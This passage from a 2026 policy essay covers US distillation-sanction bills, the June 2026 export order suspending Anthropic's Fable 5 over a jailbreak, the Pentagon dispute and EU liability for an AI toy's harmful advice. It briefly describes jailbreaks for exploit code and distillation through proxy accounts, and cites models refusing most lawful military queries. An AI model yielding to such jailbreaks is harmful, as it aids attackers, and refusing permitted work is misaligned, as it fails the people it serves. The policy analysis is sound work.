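The bill's penalties apply to "entities of concern", a term that includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they are. The tutoring company's breach would count as such an attack, so the company would be an entity of concern even though Singapore is not one of the bill's "countries of concern". Those are China, Russia and any other embargoed countries that the Secretary of State designates.

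The State Department would have 180 days to identify who had carried out attacks. It would then have to list recent attackers publicly for up to five years. A government committee would vote on whether to add companies identified in later assessments to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The vote could also cover affiliates in which they own 50% or more. The president could freeze any identified company's property that is under US jurisdiction.

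The bill also covers foreign resellers that knowingly provide accounts to companies that the provider's location rules exclude. Sanctions could therefore back up a provider's list of supported countries as well as its ban on distillation.

The sponsors justify the bill on national security grounds. The bill describes American closed models as essential to the country's economic and security interests, and extraction as a shortcut for its adversaries. Huizenga called extraction "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", PYMNTS reported. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that distillation is a loophole in American chip controls, because a Chinese company can copy an American model instead of training its own.

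Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that Chinese labs gain a great deal from distillation and lose very little when a provider catches them, so only a government can impose consequences severe enough to stop them. Anthropic's experience supports this, since a larger campaign began within two months of the company announcing tighter checks.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado supports the bill but objects to how it defines the offence. She points out that terms of service are "private contracts between companies and their users, not public law", and that they vary between providers, change often, and forbid some conduct that poses little or no security risk. She would instead define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

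| What a foreign company does | Attack under H.R. 8283? | Attack under Maldonado's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a model through thousands of false accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Trains a small model on 5,000 answers from its own account, against the provider's terms | Probably | No |
| Does the same with the provider's permission | No | No |
| Copies a model on a large scale from an account in its own name, against the provider's terms | Yes | Probably not |
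| Sells a companion app that harms teenagers, against the provider's usage policy | No | No |

Maldonado's version would still cover nearly everything the sponsors care about. The campaigns that Anthropic described would clearly still count, because they ran through fraudulent accounts. A company that copies a model under its own name would escape sanctions, but the provider could identify its account and close it.

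The bill says only that the president "may" impose sanctions, so officials would not have to freeze a tutoring company's assets over 5,000 answers. Just Security describes this discretion as a strength, since the United States can offer to withhold sanctions if a Chinese lab stops its attacks. But officials must publish the attackers' names. Maldonado expects the public list to rely on AI companies' disclosures, and wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. Without one, a wrongly listed company would struggle to answer the accusation, because the bill forbids officials to publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission.

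The choice of terms to enforce is also odd from users' point of view. Lemley and Henderson considered bans on building competing models legally weaker than bans on harmful uses, but the bill would strengthen only the bans on building models, so it would do nothing about a toymaker that ignored every rule on child safety.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In June Huizenga offered a version of it as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment instead of the State Department. The bill was still not law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. Five days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the report on Chinese models by two House chairs, which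 recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

A related bill in the US Senate is at an earlier stage. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, on 5 August, and it went to the Banking Committee. One of them, Senator Andy Kim, says it would protect national security and America's lead over its competitors.

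The White House has acted cautiously, without waiting for Congress. On 23 April its science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum describes coordinated use of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The office promises to share information with American AI companies, help them develop defences, and "explore" ways to hold the foreign entities accountable, but the memorandum imposes no penalties.

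NSTM-4 also promises to help AI companies coordinate. They already exchange some information about distillation, but as competitors they worry about antitrust law. According to Just Security, this worry will continue to limit what they share until the antitrust authorities issue clearer guidance.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was generally available for sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

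At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive barring every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips or other hardware.

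American export controls can cover foreigners who are already in the United States, because the law treats giving them access to controlled technology as an export to their home country. Greenberg Traurig warned companies about these "deemed exports" when it analysed the order.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quick, but it would have broken the order by leaving foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer in Boston, with access. It would also have locked out Americans travelling abroad. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

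The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic said the officials had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

In its later account, Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

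If these tests are right, switching off Fable 5 hindered attackers very little, since they could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials might reasonably have feared that a better jailbreak would unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, since both products use the same model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports of concern that a group linked to China might get access to Mythos this way. The Commerce Department never explained the controls, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), so outsiders can't weigh its evidence against Anthropic's.

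Anthropic argued that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to Zafar). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

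By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted more harmless requests during routine coding. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that in exchange Anthropic would look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious activity to the government.

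Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. Anthropic will give designated agencies early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and tell the government when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. So an order about nationality ended with the government receiving more of what Anthropic learns by monitoring its customers, including foreign ones. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

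### Deployers that had broken no rule

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Saturday morning, Singapore time. A company there that had built its product on Fable 5 would lose access to the model for nearly three weeks, though it had done nothing wrong.

A deployer that loses access for breaking a provider's rules can fix its product and ask for access again. After the June order, better filters or age checks would have made no difference, because the government objected to the users' nationality. The contract was not much help either, since Anthropic's terms let it stop a service that the law forbids it to provide, and they exclude compensation for lost business.

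The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it. Deployers could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available. For a companion app, switching might have meant changing one line in a settings file.

Other products were harder to move. Greenberg Traurig warned that some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to. It advised companies to trace every direct and indirect connection, including other firms' services that might still send requests to the suspended models. Companies also had to consider whether changing models would break a promise to a customer or a rule in their industry. For example, a bank that has to validate a model before using it can't finish that over a weekend.

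Deployers that rented Fable 5 through a cloud company could also face a longer wait. Anthropic said it would restore access on its own platform on 1 July, and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

A government order against a model that thousands of foreign products had used for a year would do much more harm. It is sensible for deployers to keep another company's model ready, preferably one from a different country, but a deployer with a backup has less reason to obey its provider.

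In the earlier example, complying with the provider's rules cost a deployer $50,000, and breaking them carried a 20% chance of a cut-off. Suppose there is also an independent 5% chance of a government order that cuts off every foreign deployer. A deployer that breaks the rules now has a 24% chance of losing its model, since 1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 0.24, compared with 5% for one that complies. Complying therefore lowers the risk by 19 percentage points, almost as much as the original 20.

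If losing the model would cost the deployer $400,000, those 19 points are worth $76,000, which is more than the $50,000 cost of complying. A ready substitute would cut the loss to $100,000, saving the deployer an expected $15,000 from government orders alone. If maintaining the substitute costs less than that, even an honest deployer should have one. But with a substitute in place, complying with the provider's rules is worth only $19,000, much less than it costs. The government's order barely changes the odds, but it can encourage deployers to depend less on the provider, which makes the provider's own threats much less effective.

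Congress may put such orders on a clearer legal footing. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Its sponsor, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, says the power is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm". In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models and to give AI companies a duty of care, and that their draft would also override state AI laws.

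A statute could require officials to give reasons and let the provider contest them, which would address much of Anthropic's complaint. Offshore deployers would benefit more from a notice period, or from permission to keep serving existing customers while the provider fixed the problem. Officials could not delay an order meant to stop an imminent attack, but they could usually allow a few days for a flaw that other models share.

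### A penalty for setting limits

In the dispute over Fable 5, the government thought Anthropic had too little control over how people used its model. In an earlier dispute, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's attempt to control how the military used Claude.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive contracts, and Congress created it mainly to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

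The courts have reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

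The government has a serious argument that it should decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a June fact sheet on military AI generally, describes a chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties.

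A further, practical argument is that an army can't rely on a system that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. Maldonado quotes the Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy, which calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She also cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries.

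These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but weaker reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk, a label that can lose the company business beyond the contract in dispute. Microsoft placed a comparable limit on a military customer in 2025 by withdrawing services from Israel's defence ministry over mass surveillance, and Human Rights Watch praised the move.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants providers to police offshore deployers, because providers need that same ability to do so. OpenAI could act against FoloToy's bear only because it still controlled the model after FoloToy started paying for it.

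The ruling makes it more expensive for a provider to enforce its rules against a government, but doesn't stop it from enforcing them against a toymaker. Providers can respond by treating the two differently. Anthropic's policy already lets it tailor restrictions for government customers. If providers make more such exceptions, their rules will be stricter for a toymaker in Singapore than for an army.

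## Who answers to a person harmed by an offshore product

A provider that cuts off a toymaker may protect other children, but the family of a child who is already hurt still needs someone to sue for her hospital bills.

Suppose Mia, who is six and lives in Hanover, gets a talking toy owl for Christmas in 2026. A Singapore company with no office in Europe makes the owl, which answers questions using an American provider's model. Mia asks it how to get paint off her hands. The owl suggests the spray under the sink, which is oven cleaner. Mia uses it and suffers burns that need surgery. Her losses, including compensation for pain, come to €100,000.

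Her claim would fall under new law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its implementing law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). That law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The date applies to each toy separately. If an importer sold an identical owl to a German shop in November, the old rules would still apply to that owl, even if a child received it at Christmas.

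### The toymaker

Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. The family has to prove that the owl was defective, that Mia suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, given who it is for and how they will foreseeably use it. Children's foreseeable behaviour counts, and a warning in the manual does not make an unsafe product safe. An owl for six-year-olds that recommends oven cleaner for their hands would very probably be defective.

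The toymaker's best defence is that the owl only gave Mia information. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the physical newspaper. The Directive's preamble keeps this distinction by excluding information, such as the content of an e-book.

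But the preamble also counts AI systems as software, which the Directive treats as a product. It adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. The owl's software composed the advice for Mia on the spot rather than retrieving a bad article that someone else had written, so the advice is better described as the product's behaviour. The family has the stronger argument, though courts have yet to rule on it under the new law.

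The Directive makes the family's case easier to prove. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the toymaker to disclose its evidence. If the toymaker fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the burns, is likely, and they do not have to explain how the model works. The toymaker may try to rebut these presumptions.

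The family still needs some evidence of what the owl told Mia. A disclosure order covers only what the defendant has, and providers often store conversations for 30 days or not at all. Photographing the transcript in the toy's app that evening may help the parents' case more than any legal presumption.

A German court could hear the case and apply German law, because the injury happened in Germany. Collecting damages would be harder, because Singapore's courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted its court's authority. If the toymaker ignores the German lawsuit, the family may have to sue again in Singapore, where the company may have few assets either.

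### Importers, warehouses and marketplaces

The Directive addresses this problem by making a foreign manufacturer's importer and authorised representative liable alongside it. The importer is the business that first places the product on the EU market. The authorised representative is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. If the toy has neither, the family can sue a fulfilment company, which performs at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) without owning the goods. The definition excludes postal and parcel services, so the courier who delivers the owl to Mia is not liable to her under these rules.

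An online marketplace that stores and posts the owl is therefore a fulfilment company. A marketplace that only arranges the sale can be liable only if it presented the sale so that an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the toy. The family must then ask it to identify a liable company in the EU, or whoever supplied it with the toy. It becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

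| How the family bought the owl | Who else in the EU may have to pay |
|---|---|
| From a German shop that imported it | The shop, as importer |
| Through a marketplace that posted it from its own warehouse in Poland | The authorised representative or, if there is no representative or importer, the marketplace |
| Through a marketplace, with the parcel coming from Singapore | The authorised representative, if there is one; otherwise perhaps the marketplace |
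| From the toymaker's website, with the parcel coming from Singapore | The authorised representative, if there is one; otherwise nobody in the delivery chain |

EU product-safety rules already require a toy to have a responsible company in the Union, but an offshore seller can ignore them, just as Clearview ignored its duty to appoint a representative. A marketplace can also escape liability by naming a representative that has an EU address but no money to pay a claim. The Product Liability Directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims who can't collect from anyone, but doesn't require them to.

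The rules on fulfilment companies may do more to prevent injuries than to compensate people for them. A warehouse that could owe €100,000 because of another company's toy owl has good reason to ask whether the toymaker has a representative and insurance before accepting the stock. *Produkthaftungsrecht-Reform*, in the trade magazine VerkehrsRundschau, has warned freight companies that also do fulfilment work about this liability.

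### Is a rented model a component?

If the family bought the owl from the toymaker's website, the American provider may be the only solvent company left to claim against. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. But the model runs in a data centre, perhaps in Virginia, and connects to the owl over the internet rather than being installed in it.

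The definitions seem broad enough to cover the model. A component can be intangible, and it can be a "related service", meaning a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. The owl can't hold a conversation without the model. The toymaker must also control the service, which here means only that it supplied the service or agreed to its integration. The preamble gives a voice assistant as an example of a related service but excludes internet access, which the toymaker can't control. It also says that software is a product even when customers reach it through the cloud.

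The provider could object that a "manufacturer" must make a product, while it supplies a service, but this is hard to reconcile with the preamble's treatment of cloud software. It has a better argument that it supplied the model to a customer in Singapore, because a company that never placed its product on the EU market has a defence. The family would reply that the Directive counts any supply "for distribution, consumption or use on the Union market", and that the provider's own list of supported countries includes Germany.

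Even if the model is a component, the family has to show that the model itself was defective. The provider is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the owl's design or in the toymaker's instructions to it. The outcome could therefore depend largely on the text the toymaker's server added to Mia's question.

If that text said the user was six and the model still recommended oven cleaner, the model looks defective. If the toymaker told the model to treat every user as an adult, or removed a warning before the owl spoke, the provider has a strong defence. Many real cases will be less clear. The toymaker's instructions might say "You are a friendly owl" without mentioning age, and a court would have to decide whether a safe model should have inferred that the user was a child.

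A provider that forbids children's products would point to its usage policy, which is relevant evidence of what the model was for. But the policy can't remove liability, because the Directive prevents companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. A court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. PIRG had found toys on sale whose makers claimed to use models from a provider that bans such products, so the provider would struggle to argue that the owl was unforeseeable.

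If both companies are liable, the family can recover the full €100,000 from either. If the provider paid Mia the full amount and a court assigned 80% of the responsibility to the toymaker, the provider would have a claim for €80,000 against the toymaker in Singapore. The indemnity clause in their contract might let the provider recover more, if the toymaker could pay.

A damages award against the provider is also easier to collect than the Greek fine against Clearview was. Many American states, including California, enforce foreign judgments for damages, but not fines, if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction. The injured person may even be able to sue someone in the EU. The Directive extends liability to the authorised representative of a foreign component manufacturer, and the AI Act requires most foreign makers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. It is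 also unclear whether that representative is liable for a defective toy.

The family is worse off if the toymaker ran an open-weight model itself. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A toymaker that builds such software into its product is liable for the result, and the developer is not.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act gives Mia no right to compensation. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue a careless AI company, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Mia's family can still bring a negligence claim under ordinary German law, for example if the provider received complaints about the owl and did nothing.

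The Act divides the work of prevention. Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build on it. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. Under the Act, the toymaker is the "provider" of the finished system and must tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

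If the system is high-risk, Article 25 also requires the toymaker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the toymaker needs to comply. Under the same article, a company that turns someone else's general AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal role of provider. The original provider must cooperate with that company unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a use, so a usage policy can reduce what its author owes to customers that ignore it.

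The owl may not count as high-risk. An AI system in a toy is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and if toy law requires an outside body to assess the product. Makers of most toys can do the assessment themselves if they follow published standards.

Even if the owl qualifies, those duties have not started, because the Digital Omnibus amendments of 2026 postponed part of the Act (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-Verordnung*, 2026).

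| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, including Article 25, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, including Article 25, for AI in regulated products such as toys | 2 August 2028 |

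When Mia gets her owl, the provider must already describe its model to the toymaker, but Article 25 does not yet require the toymaker to obtain the provider's help in making the toy safe. The product liability rules apply despite this delay, and they may be more useful to her because they don't depend on whether the toy is high-risk.

### If Mia lived in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so the outcome would depend partly on where she lived. The foreign toymaker might not have to answer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker who lost four fingers to a machine could not sue its British maker in New Jersey, because the company had not directed its business at that state. A toymaker that advertises and ships to Californians is easier to sue in California.

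State courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for defective products that other companies sell through them. A California appeals court ruled in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that a Hong Kong company sold through its site and Amazon stored and shipped. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control. The seller was in China and did not respond to the lawsuit, but the court held that Amazon was not a "seller" because it had never owned the remote.

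The component parts doctrine is the closest rule for the model provider. In its usual form, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the final design and the integration made the product defective. A provider that sells standard API access to thousands of customers rarely participates in designing a toy. Mia's lawyers would therefore have to prove that the model was defective as sold, much as they would in Germany, but without the Directive's presumptions.

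The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI companion app after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was liable.

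The ruling is encouraging for claimants, but Google's position was unusual. Former Google engineers had founded Character.AI, and the complaint alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google had substantially participated in integrating its technology. A provider that only sells a Singapore toymaker access to its model could easily distinguish its case from Google's.

Legislators have filled only part of the gap. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. This removes one defense but does not establish that the provider is responsible for a customer's toy. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue the developers of defective AI systems. It would also require foreign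 developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. That would help a family find the toymaker, but the company might still be unable to pay damages.

### How responsibility gets lost

An injured child rarely has to look to so many possible defendants. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the structure of the AI industry causes this problem. Older computer systems also had many authors, but one organisation usually assembled and controlled the finished product. When software consists of rented services, the result comes from all the companies working together, but each controls its own part and typically nobody controls the whole chain.

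Each company also usually knows little about the supply chain beyond its direct suppliers and customers, or perhaps one step further. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". A proper risk assessment of the owl requires knowledge of both the model's training and the toy's use, so neither the provider nor the toymaker can do one alone.

Cobbe and colleagues think providers benefit from this arrangement and reinforce it. A provider can use the API and the contract to change or withdraw its service at any time, while disclaiming responsibility for what customers do with it. Anthropic's current terms still fit this description fairly well, since they include a broad power to suspend service and an indemnity clause.

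The paper also criticised the draft AI Act, warning that it would make downstream companies responsible for training and testing that only the model's developer could do. The final Act meets some of this criticism, because Article 53 puts duties directly on the developer and Article 25 requires cooperation in high-risk cases. But the Act doesn't help much when a downstream company in Singapore ignores it.

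Under the new liability rules, Mia's family does not have to work out how much each company contributed, because any liable company must pay her in full and can dispute the shares with the others afterwards. The paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems fairer to the companies, but if a court applied it to Mia's compensation and found the provider 20% responsible, she would receive €20,000 and be unable to collect the remaining €80,000.

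The family may also be unable to find out which company provided the owl's AI model. The toymaker may offer a choice of models, as FoloToy does, and the owl's box may name none of them or the wrong one. Under the Directive, the three-year period for bringing a claim starts only when the family knows, or should know, whom they can sue. But identifying the provider still normally requires the toymaker's help. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that even researchers have relatively little documentation of which companies supply which.

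Cobbe and colleagues suggest extending the accountability horizon through know-your-customer checks and monitoring for misuse, among other measures. Providers already use these tools selectively. Liability might give them a reason to apply the tools to toymakers.

### Would liability improve providers' policing?

Liability could lead a provider to check some customers and refuse others. Suppose, for example, that 90% of toymakers are careful and have a 0.1% chance each year of causing an injury that costs $200,000. The other 10% are careless and have a 5% chance. The expected cost of injuries is $200 a year for a careful toymaker and $10,000 for a careless one, or $1,180 on average. The provider can find out whether a toymaker is careful or careless with a $200 review.

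An offshore toymaker that spends $7,300 a year on the model, like the companion app in the earlier examples, might bring the provider $3,650 in profit. Without liability, the provider has no financial reason to review applicants. If it has to pay for every injury and can recover nothing from the toymaker, it earns $2,470 per applicant by serving everyone and $2,905 by reviewing all applicants and serving only the careful ones, so it will start reviewing them.

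A toymaker a tenth of that size brings in only $365, which changes the result. If the toymaker is insured and in the provider's own country, the provider might recover 80% of what it pays out.

| Toymaker | Provider's profit if it serves everyone | Provider's profit if it reviews all and serves the careful | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore, spends $7,300 | $2,470 | $2,905 | Reviews |
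| Offshore, spends $730 | −$815 | −$52 | Refuses |
| Domestic and insured, spends $730 | $129 | $93 | Serves without a review |

The two small toymakers' products are equally likely to hurt a child, but the provider refuses only the offshore company because it can't recover its money from that company. A careful developer in Nairobi or Hanoi would lose access for being small and far away. Kraakman's concern about harm to innocent third parties applies to this developer.

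These figures are invented, and real reviews make mistakes. The size of the effect depends heavily on how often injured people sue and win. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models, possibly because proving that a modification caused the harm is hard. If few victims can prove their cases, providers will change little because they will expect to pay little in damages. Liability will also work better for burns than for the harm done by an AI companion that slowly isolates a teenager. The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and a family would have trouble showing which of thousands of messages caused it.

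A duty that depends on knowledge can discourage a company from monitoring, as the Prodigy decision did. No-fault liability has an advantage here, because under the Directive a provider is liable for a defective model whether or not it monitored. Monitoring therefore does not create the liability, and it may prevent the injury. The provider might still prefer to keep few records, since a court could order it to disclose them.

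Instead of refusing customers, providers could also charge more for children's products or require toymakers to carry insurance, which would let an insurer price the risk. A careful offshore company could then get access by meeting those terms, but a careless one might move to an open-weight model, where nobody reviews its product and the model's developer may owe Mia nothing.

A narrower rule would protect small foreign customers better. Legislators could make the provider pay only if the toymaker is out of reach and the provider skipped a specified review. In the example, the provider would then earn about $129 per applicant by reviewing small offshore toymakers and serving the careful ones, so it would no longer refuse them all. EU countries can't adopt this rule for product liability by themselves, because the Directive forbids them to offer less protection than it does, but American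 states could. However, a child hurt by a toymaker that had passed the review would again have nobody to compensate her, unless the rule also required the toymaker to carry insurance.

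## Who checks the provider

Clearview never paid its European fines, but it got a careful hearing in Britain. The Information Commissioner announced that it meant to fine the company just over £17 million, considered its objections, and then fined it about £7.5 million. Clearview appealed, and the case is still in the courts. FoloToy, by contrast, lost access to OpenAI's models within a day of a consumer group's report.

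Public law varies between countries, but a company facing a regulator's penalty can normally expect published rules, notice, reasons, a chance to respond, a proportionate penalty, and an independent appeal. In the United States, a federal agency must usually tell a licence holder in writing what it did wrong and let it fix the problem before withdrawing the licence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to hear people before acting against them, and to give reasons.

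These duties bind public authorities. A provider owes a deployer only what the contract or some other law requires, which for an ordinary API customer is much less.

| What a regulator normally owes | What OpenAI and Anthropic offer |
|---|---|
| Published rules | Yes, though the provider can change them alone |
| Notice | OpenAI usually allows about seven days after a warning about high-risk requests. Anthropic gives 30 days before termination, but promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension |
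| Reasons | Both send notices, but neither promises to show its evidence |
| A hearing | No right to one before the decision; the customer can appeal afterwards |
| Proportion | Both use milder penalties, but neither is bound to try them first |
| Independent appeal | The provider's own staff decide appeals; a dispute may then go to arbitration |

Google's general API terms are harsher. They let Google end a developer's access at any time and for any reason.

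The comparison is a little unfair to providers, because regulators can also act first in an emergency. The American rule on licences makes an exception where public health or safety requires it, or where the holder broke the law wilfully. A teddy bear that discusses sexual fetishes with children would surely fall under that exception. But a regulator that closes a business without warning normally has to give it a hearing soon afterwards, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise one.

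Arbitration gives an Anthropic customer an independent decision. But the arbitrator would mostly consider whether Anthropic *reasonably believed* the customer was breaking the rules, and that belief could be reasonable but wrong.

How much procedure a deployer deserves depends on what it stands to lose. The US Supreme Court set out a test for government decisions in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost of that safeguard to the government. The same reasoning works for a provider. One deployer in the earlier examples would lose $400,000 if it were cut off. If one suspension in ten were a mistake, the average loss from mistakes would be $40,000 per suspension. A $200 conversation with the customer that caught half of the mistakes would save $20,000 on average. For a student's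 account worth $10 a month, the same conversation would be a waste of money, and an automatic ban with an appeal form is probably fair.

Where waiting would be dangerous, the provider could suspend the account first and hold the conversation the next day.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes figures on its bans. For July to December 2025, it reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. Owners appealed 3.6% of the bans, and 3.3% of those appeals succeeded, so Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 850.

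The share of bans overturned on appeal, about 0.1%, is the error rate only if everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned appealed. If they were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, 3.3% of all bans, or about 47,000, would have been mistakes. The true figure is probably somewhere in between if Anthropic's reviewers recognised every mistake they reviewed, but it could be higher if they tended to confirm the first decision.

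Social media companies reverse a much larger share of the decisions that their users challenge, about 30% of roughly 165 million challenges in the EU, according to the European Commission. Most of those challenges concerned single posts, though, and many of Anthropic's bans must have hit fraudulent accounts whose owners opened new ones instead of appealing. A low reversal rate could mean either that a provider's bans were accurate or that its appeals were perfunctory.

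The totals don't separate deployers from people who chat with Claude, either. A business that lost its only model counts the same as a spammer who lost one of many accounts. To judge its own risk, a deployer would need to know how many paying API customers Anthropic suspended, under which rules, how long they waited for an answer, and how many regained access.

OpenAI's regular reports on misuse describe particular networks it has banned, such as fraud rings and propaganda operations. They help readers understand what OpenAI catches, but they don't give the share of bans later reversed, so they can't show how often it is wrong.

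The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The criteria in its first edition, in 2023, included whether a developer explains how it enforces its usage policy, gives users a justification when it acts against them, and offers an appeal. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index found the companies especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using their models.

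The fall in the average is weak evidence about enforcement. The researchers had changed both the questions and the mix of companies, and most of the hundred questions have nothing to do with bans.

### EU duties to give reasons

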